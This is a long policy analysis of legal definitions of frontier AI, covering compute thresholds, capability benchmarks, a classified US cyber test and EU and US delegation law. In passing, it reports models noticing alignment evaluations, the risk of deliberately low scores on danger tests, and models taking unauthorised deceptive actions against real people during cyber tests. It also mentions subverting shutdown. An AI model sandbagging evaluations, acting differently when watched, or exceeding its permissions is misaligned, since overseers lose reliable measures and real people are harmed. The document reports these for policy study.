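The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and published estimates for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The choice of method alone can change an estimate several-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average across capability levels and 16-fold from the median of the same data.

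The highest rates also seem unlikely to last for three years. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that is typical, developers will find it harder to reproduce a frontier capability at a small scale than the formula implies. The same experiments suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls only 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, though they left out gains from better data. The bottom row of the table also implies that developers could match a current frontier model with about a four-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is hard to believe.

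Even so, at every rate in Ho's range, the compute requirement falls below 10^25 FLOP within about three and a half years, and the Commission's threshold is already about three years old.

### One number cannot correct both errors

Raising the threshold exempts ordinary models, but also efficient models that may be just as capable as those it used to cover. Lowering it brings both kinds of model under the law. Whether a regulator should raise or lower it depends on what the law is for.

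If the law is meant to cover the most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations would have reached about 10^28 by October 2026. If the law is instead meant to cover any model that can do what a 10^26 model could do in 2023, the threshold should fall. At Ho's rate, it would be about 10^23 by the same date, a factor of 100,000 lower than under the first approach.

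Most proposals would raise the threshold. Ansari, Erben and colleagues, who wrote one of the most detailed technical defences of the EU's threshold, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. A rising threshold suits a law about the frontier, but not one about a danger such as help with biological weapons, because more people can obtain such help as it becomes cheaper.

### What training compute misses

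Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The current thresholds count this stage, but their wording leaves room for dispute over whether to include the compute used to write the attempts. A model uses about 2 operations per parameter to write a token and about 6 to learn from one. A model with 100 billion parameters that first trains on 12 trillion tokens therefore uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If it then writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best tenth, the learning brings the total to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Writing the attempts takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model above the threshold if it counts.

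The EU's rule on synthetic data probably covers the attempts, but the two state laws do not make clear whether they count.

A larger problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credits reasoning models, which developers train largely with reinforcement learning.

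A better model can therefore use less compute than its predecessor. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, would not have been a frontier model under the California law that took effect a few months later.

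None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses while answering. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second study by the same researcher, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The study did not measure this hundredfold reduction, but the illustration shows how a developer could shift compute from training to answering, where the thresholds don't count it.

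*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways regulators could respond by monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models after training. It finds that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already run commercially, but the rating covers only whether the technology exists. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state determined to evade them, and a user who retrains an openly available model can remove the safeguards inside it. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

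Rules on use would also fall on different companies. After a developer trains a model, cloud providers and their customers run it millions of times, and monitoring those runs means monitoring what people ask. A legislature could not simply add the compute used to answer queries to the training-compute total, because nobody knows the amount before release and it keeps growing as people use the model.

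Distilling a small model from a large one is easier to measure but causes just as much difficulty for a threshold. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below every current threshold. DistilBERT is tiny by today's standards, so the same reduction may not be possible for frontier models. The EU would count the computation used to generate the small model's training examples, but its rule does not clearly include the compute used to train the large model.

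The thresholds also apply to single models, while companies increasingly sell systems. *Beyond Training* notes that a modest model can become much more useful when software gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. A company can also run many copies of a model that divide up the work. None of this adds to training compute, so it doesn't affect whether a model meets the thresholds.

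### Evidence from pretraining loss

New data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining, the first stage of training, has itself begun to improve faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

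This does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is almost three years newer and far more capable. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

The figures also do not show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more compute, the distinction that matters for a threshold. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up using compute it already had. If so, much of the acceleration was a one-time gain.

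METR's earlier study of Anthropic is more direct evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found the company's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If the finding is roughly right, efficiency estimates based on older models are more likely to be too low than too high.

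Pachocki proposes that AI companies use loss, with other measurements, to set shared limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary of the argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

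The same objection applies to training compute, which is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Compute becomes less reliable as a proxy over time, partly because the technology changes and partly because companies have an incentive to find whatever the law does not count.

### The supercomputer threshold

The United States has already tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a numerical threshold. It restricted exports of powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes, and it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine of at least 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 it had raised the minimum to 1,500.

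In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before they sold a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The president could raise the limit, but each increase took effect only after a 180-day congressional review. In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the limit.

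President Clinton announced an increase in the limit to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, then to 12,500 and 28,000 during 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. President Bush announced raising it to 190,000 a year later. Congress had meanwhile cut the review period from 180 days to 60, because a new limit could be out of date by the time it applied.

The threshold's unit, MTOPS, was becoming inadequate as well as its level. MTOPS described single machines, but a buyer could link many ordinary computers into a cluster as powerful as a machine it could not import. Congress's auditors criticised the system on these grounds in December 2000. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure that counts floating-point operations and weights them by type of processor. Officials had raised the threshold five times in under three years, but they took more than five years after the auditors' report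 to replace the unit.

Every revision after 1997 raised the export limit. Computer makers lost sales whenever the limit was too low and lobbied to raise it, while nobody had a similar commercial reason to ask for a stricter one. Frontier AI thresholds face the same uneven pressure, as the French and German requests for a higher EU figure suggest. However, an outdated export limit could block the sale of an ordinary desktop computer, whereas an outdated frontier threshold mostly means extra testing and paperwork for a company that can afford a very large training run.

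### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that the thresholds measure danger accurately. *Beyond Training* calls them a useful "pre-screen", necessary but not sufficient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, describes thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary". On this view, compute is an easy way to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence then determines which of them need strict rules.

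Defenders of a compute threshold can also argue that new capabilities usually appear first in models from very large training runs. An old threshold would still cover those models, so the public would learn about a new danger before cheaper models with the same capabilities spread. This is a good argument for keeping some compute threshold, although the GPT-5 estimates suggest that 10^26 may already be too high to rely on. It also offers little reassurance about the cheaper models. Ho notes that if software progress is fast, the first model able to help novices develop biological weapons could soon be followed by ones that novices can afford to train themselves.

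The reply suits European law better than American, because rebuttal and designation give the EU a second step that California and New York lack.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommended a way to revise or replace the metric, as well as the number. SB 53 leaves both to the legislature.

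## Can a test of capabilities replace the compute threshold?

Instead of relying on compute as a proxy, a legislature could define frontier AI by ability, and it could do so in four main ways:

- a fixed score, such as 50% or more on a named test;
- a position relative to the best models, such as "no more than a year behind";
- a listed dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help;
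- unfamiliarity, so that the definition covers any model unlike those the regulator has already examined.

### Fixed scores

A fixed test score is precise and technology-neutral, and outsiders can check it once the model is on sale. But the tests go out of date.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer model could use tools and the earlier ones could not. But if a legislature had set its threshold at 40% in early 2025, five times the best score at the time, the leading model would have far exceeded it in under two years. Cheaper models usually reach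 the same score later, so the threshold would then cover models that are no longer at the frontier, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold does.

A law that names a test must also specify the version. Humanity's Last Exam has since been refined by its makers into a set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). A high score on either version is weak evidence of danger, because the questions test academic knowledge and reasoning. Nobody knows what score would correspond to a serious risk.

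SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, failed in a different way. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and declared in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised their scores. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. A legal threshold based on this test could therefore have covered models that had memorised answers and missed models that wrote good code. The test lasted 18 months, which is less time than the European Commission took to define a significant incident under NIS2.

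A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that evaluates models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations measure how well a model behaves rather than what it can do, and the finding doesn't prove that the model changed its answers. But a test of dangerous abilities only works if the model performs as well as it can, and a regulator can't assume this of a model that nearly always considers the possibility that it is being tested.

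A capability threshold would also give developers just above it a reason to want low scores, whereas they now compete for high ones. A developer could train its model to refuse certain tasks, or give it little time to reason during the test. This would be hard to hide on a general test, because developers advertise their models' general abilities to customers. It would be easier to hide on a test of biological weapons ability, which no developer advertises.

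### Keeping pace with the best models

A relative definition, such as the EU's "high-impact capabilities", sets a standard that rises with the technology, whereas SB 1047 used a fixed comparison with 2024. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and acknowledges that this is a "moving relative benchmark".

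A time lag largely removes the usual objection that a developer cannot see what its competitors are about to release. Suppose a regulator combines several tests into an index, and the best released model scores 60 on 1 January 2027. Under a rule of "no more than a year behind", a model released on 1 January 2028 counts as frontier AI if it scores at least 60. Its developer has had a year to learn that threshold, and the model will later drop out of the definition automatically as the threshold rises.

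The result still depends on what the index measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculates that in early December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had reported a longer gap for cybersecurity. If both gaps hold, a one-year rule would cover the best open models on either measure, but a five-month rule would cover them only if the index measured general ability rather than hacking.

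A relative definition also stops covering older models that are still dangerous, which is the main weakness of a rising compute threshold. It is better suited to duties meant for the newest models, such as reporting unexpected behaviour.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret test

The US government has chosen a dangerous ability, hacking, as its measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order creates a category, the "covered frontier model", and a procedure for giving the government early access to such models.

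1. Officials build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA share responsibility for this.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the director of CISA and others.
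4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. One aim is to let them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before others have the model.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the general release may come later. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The order does not explain why the government gets access, but press reports cited by Just Security suggest that the access gives officials time to find and deal with vulnerabilities. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

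The order also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Tech Policy Press gives the example of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale, but WSGR Data Advisor expects the real meaning to emerge inside the classified process. This makes it much easier for the definition to keep up with technology, because the order requires officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, and they can replace an outdated test without notice and comment or a vote in Congress. They had 60 days to build the first version, a pace similar to NIST's on critical software. The reason is also similar, since the order imposes no penalty on a company that meets the definition.

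### What is known of the framework

The voluntary part of the scheme needed a written framework within the same 60 days. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not describe the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final text with a group of companies, and people briefed on the meetings described the text to reporters.

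Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the same thing. During the government's review, detailed logs would record who uses the model, and employees, who Nolan takes to include the developer's own staff, would have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch rather than early versions.

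If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order. The order refers only to a threshold of cyber ability, while the framework also requires a model to be "state-of-the-art", so a model that could still do great damage might drop out once better ones appeared. Leaving out open models is harder to defend as a way to catch the right cases. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, even though nobody can recall them afterwards. Nolan points out that the framework therefore misses the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The exclusion spares open developers the burden of review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

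Attempts to obtain the text have mostly failed. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it in August and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, under rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had signed a letter asking for the text to be published.

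On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the central questions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records, which includes a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest of these dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently applying the category more than a month before they finished the framework. No later disclosure had come to light by early December.

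### The case for secrecy and the case against

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws or techniques the NSA uses. Publishing it would also let developers train on the questions, which helped make SWE-bench Verified unreliable.

These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the standard a model must meet than to the test questions. The government could state that a model counts as frontier AI if it can, for example, break into a well-maintained corporate network without human help, and keep the test networks classified. NIST's public list of attributes for critical software shows that officials can describe a security-sensitive function in words. Officials may have reasons for hiding the threshold too, but they have not given any.

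The government's reasons for withholding the framework itself are less consistent. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast things merely because they were unclassified. In October the government relied partly on the freedom of information law's exemption for properly classified material, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document between those dates, or the August remark may not have described it accurately. The government also cited commercial confidentiality, because the trusted partners came from companies' customer lists. That would justify withholding names but not the definition of a covered model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

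Developers' main complaint is about the decision, not the paperwork. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company that declines to join the programme can still be given the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his description of the test as "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for answering their questions. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that a developer has limited ability to challenge the result. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but was concerned about how vaguely the government would choose models.

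The label may also matter more than one would expect in a voluntary scheme. WSGR Data Advisor considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied such controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. The White House denies that it oversees all new models, and the export controls rested on a separate power, so these events do not prove that the order is mandatory. They do show that refusing a request could harm a company, which gives companies a reason to find out whether their models are covered.

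Supporters see the benchmark as the most valuable part of the order. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's order, because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is fair in principle, since a direct test of hacking ability would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But it assumes that the benchmark works, which nobody outside the government can check.

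The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes to partly remedy this by bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would improve the test without revealing it, but developers would know no more than before about where the threshold lies. If Congress attached penalties to the same definition, that lack of information would also become a legal problem, because US law requires fair notice of what a rule covers.

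### The "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a public list of abilities backed by heavy penalties. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, to stop developers before they reach superintelligence.

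*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported "match or exceed" as "exceeds", which would be a much narrower test. A model that only equals people at many kinds of office work might meet the sponsors' definition but not the one Cappelletti reported.

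*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill covers AI that people already use, because its sponsors say existing systems have the traits it would ban. The summary gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that the agency would have developers remove: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Recent events support the article's argument about cyberattacks. Nolan reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.

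For the sponsors, this is a reason to pass the bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the bill's purpose as stopping the construction of "machines humans cannot control". A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. If models already attack real targets without permission, a definition that covers them does what the sponsors intended. Whether the definition is too broad depends on the bill's purpose, and the two sides disagree about that purpose.

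Regardless of that dispute, the list is too imprecise, because an ability comes in degrees and whether a model shows it depends on the conditions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. A similar breach by a Meta model followed a contractor's mistake in setting up the test. "Conducting unauthorised cyberattacks" could describe these cases, or a weak model that a criminal uses to guess passwords. Since individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill, it would need to state how capable a model must be, under what conditions, and with which safeguards in place. With those details added, the list starts to resemble a set of fixed scores and needs the same maintenance.

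### Models the regulator has not seen before

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 defines a "new chemical substance" as one that is not on an inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, so nobody has to predict a substance's danger to apply the definition. A manufacturer must notify the agency at least 90 days before producing a new substance, so that the agency can assess the risk. Once production begins, the substance joins the inventory and is no longer new. The agency can also require notice when somebody plans a "significant new use" of an existing substance.

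An AI version could require developers to give notice before releasing a model with an ability that no previously examined model had. Each review would change the standard, so the definition would update automatically. It would also cover abilities that nobody anticipated, which a list of dangerous abilities cannot. Giving an existing model new tools, or using it in a new setting such as a power station, could count as a new use.

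The comparison with chemicals fails because it is harder to define when a model is new. A chemist can compare a molecule's structure with the inventory, but every newly trained model has different parameters, so every model is literally new. The regulator would have to decide which differences matter, probably by comparing test results, and would then depend on benchmarks again. Familiarity is also a poor sign of safety. About 62,000 substances already in use, including asbestos, were added to the first chemical inventory without review. Similarly, a model able to help someone make a pathogen would not count as new if earlier models could already do so.

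Speed would be another concern. Congress's auditors reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing new chemicals since 2016. A delay of several months might be tolerable for a solvent that will sell for decades, but it could take up much of a model's commercial life.

### The five tests applied

| Definition | Can a developer know in advance? | Does it catch the right cases? | Can it keep up? | Would it survive in court? | Is it hard to avoid? |
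|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | It knows the threshold, but not its own score before training | Only if the test measures the danger | Needs a new test every year or two | Probably, if the test is sound | No; a developer can train a model to score low |
| Relative position, with a one-year lag | Same as for a fixed score | Catches the leaders, but drops older models that remain dangerous | The level moves by itself; the tests need replacing | Better if the law fixes the method of comparison | Fairly; competitors set the level |
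| Listed dangerous ability | Only if the law states a level and publishes it | Best in principle | Someone must add new abilities | Doubtful if the standard is vague or secret and carries penalties | Fairly, if the test covers open models and prevents deliberate failure |
| Unfamiliarity | Only with a public record of what the regulator has examined | Catches surprises, but misses known dangers | Each review updates it | Needs a clear rule on what counts as new | Partly; a developer can claim that its model resembles an older one |

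None of the four matches training compute in the first column, because a test cannot be run until there is a model. This hardly matters for duties that begin at release, such as publishing test results. A developer could run the official test a few weeks before release, so the law would not need a compute threshold for these duties.

Some duties have to begin well before launch. Nolan recounts that OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents were struggling with security tasks in tests of an unreleased model. A definition that applied only shortly before launch would have come too late. A regulator could require tests at intervals during training, but it would first have to decide which training runs to test, and compute is still the only measure available on the first day of a run.

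## Who may update a definition, and how fast?

Compute thresholds and test scores need revising every year or two, so somebody must have the legal power to revise them. Legislatures in the EU and the US can delegate that power only within limits, and a developer that objects to a new definition can ask a court to enforce those limits.

### What the EU legislature must decide itself

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the treaties that serve as the EU's constitution. Chamon (2018), in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU*, finds two separate requirements in the article, and a delegated act must meet both. The first, essentiality, means that the Commission may supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. The second, specificity, means that the law must define the objectives,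 content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

The leading case on what is essential, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-355/10* (2012), concerned rules for joint sea patrols. The EU's border code allowed "additional measures governing surveillance" of the external borders, and the Council used this power to adopt the rules in 2010. They allowed patrols to stop and search ships, seize them, and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament did not block the rules when it had the chance, but it later sued, and the Court annulled them. The Court kept the rules in effect until the legislature could replace them.

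Under the Court's test, rules are essential if adopting them requires "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the [EU] legislature" (quoted in a legal note by the Council of the European Union, 2012). The case arose under the procedure that preceded Article 290, but Chamon (2013) considers it just as important for delegated acts. Chamon objects, however, that the phrase "political choices" does little to clarify which rules are essential.

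Later judgments make the line somewhat clearer. In 2017 the Court let the Commission require member states to set up independent bodies to supervise traffic-information services, because these bodies could only collect information and write reports. Chamon suggests that bodies with powers to search premises and impose fines would have needed legislation. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission could not have added a hardship exception to the rules on free carbon allowances, because the legislature had chosen uniform rules for each industry and case-by-case exceptions would have contradicted that choice.

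The most useful precedent for AI is a case about energy labels for vacuum cleaners. A directive called for the labels to give information about energy consumption "during use". The Commission's detailed rules in effect meant testing vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers, because it considered only those tests reproducible. Dyson, a manufacturer, sued. The General Court, the EU's lower court, deferred to the Commission's technical judgement, but was overruled in 2017. The Court of Justice held that the Commission has wide discretion in how it uses a power, but not in deciding the limits of that power. Consumption in real use was an essential element of the directive, so the tests had to come as close to real use as possible. The General Court annulled the rules in 2018, more than five years after the Commission had adopted them.

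A regulator of frontier AI could easily make the same mistake, because a simple benchmark may be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. If the Commission adopted one as its test of "high-impact capabilities", a developer could argue, as Dyson did, that the method does not measure what the legislature named. The developer could bring this challenge before the Commission applied the rule to it, because companies can now challenge a delegated act that directly concerns them and needs no further measures to take effect.

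Political controversy alone does not make a choice an essential element of a law. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to add nuclear energy and fossil gas, under certain conditions, to the EU's list of sustainable investments. Austria sued and lost, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). The General Court rejected the argument that nuclear energy was an essential element because it was politically contested. Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission’s classification of nuclear energy* reports that the court noted that the basic law followed a principle of technological neutrality and expressly excluded only power from solid fossil fuels. The basic law's neutral wording therefore gave the Commission more room to adapt the list.

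The renewable energy federation EREF (2025) called the ruling "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear". Its members compete with both for investment, but the complaint also has a legal basis, since the ruling is hard to reconcile with a test based on political choices. The Court of Justice might have been stricter. It corrected the General Court's reading of the Commission's powers in all three of the later cases that Chamon discusses.

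### The AI Act's procedure

Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for changing the 10^25 threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* reproduces the article with the July 2026 amendments.

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has chosen. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
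3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of member states. Neither can amend the text.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

The objection period is a month longer than under the Cyber Resilience Act, and so is the possible extension.

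The Commission's power over the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power by about November 2028, nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but existing delegated acts would stay in force. This is a mild sunset clause because it ends only the power to change the definition. If the power lapsed, developers would keep their duties under whatever threshold applied on the last day.

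The Act contains no deadline for using the power. As LexisNexis points out, if a law does not specify timing, the Commission decides when to act.

### A new number and a new measure

Raising the training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs looks legally safe. The legislature expressly allowed the Commission to amend the threshold and gave reasons for doing so. The threshold also creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, so changing it does not alter the definition of those capabilities.

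A modest reduction in the threshold should be safe for the same reasons, but a drastic one might not be. If the threshold fell to 10^23 FLOP, the presumption would apply to nearly every model that the Commission's guidelines treat as general-purpose. Imposing lighter duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on a few was a political choice, and a threshold that removed this difference would look much like the hardship exception that the Court ruled out in 2016.

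Replacing compute with another measure would be riskier, though the essentiality requirement may not be the reason. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats the compute figure as a presumption about capabilities, and argues that a model must also pose a "systemic risk" as the Act separately defines it. On this reading, capabilities and risk are the essential elements, and compute is only evidence of capabilities.

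Specificity is the greater obstacle. The text published by the European Commission lets the Commission "amend the thresholds" and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". That does not clearly include deleting the compute threshold, the only measure to which the legislature attached a presumption. Keeping the threshold and adding benchmarks would fit the wording much better. Even then, it is unclear whether a benchmark score could create a second presumption or only help the Commission assess a model's capabilities.

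Designation avoids these problems, since the Commission can designate a model without a delegated act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model that used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper is right that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but a protein model may not count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. Designation also applies to one model at a time, so it suits an unusual case better than a general shift in how developers build AI.

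### How much Congress can delegate

The US Constitution leaves Congress more room to delegate than Article 290 leaves the EU legislature. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let an agency make rules if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that courts have accepted guidance as loose as "generally fair and equitable".

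In 2019 Justice Gorsuch argued in a dissent for a stricter rule, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Court declined, by six votes to three, to adopt a similar rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which services the fund supports.

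The statute behind the fund has an adaptable definition of universal service: "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must establish periodically, taking account of advances in technology. The FCC must also consider, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether most residential customers already have it. The Court held that such criteria gave the FCC enough guidance. Congress could define frontier AI in a similar way, and this ruling is the best available evidence that such a definition would survive a nondelegation challenge. But three justices dissented, so a drafter has good reason to include more guidance than the current test requires.

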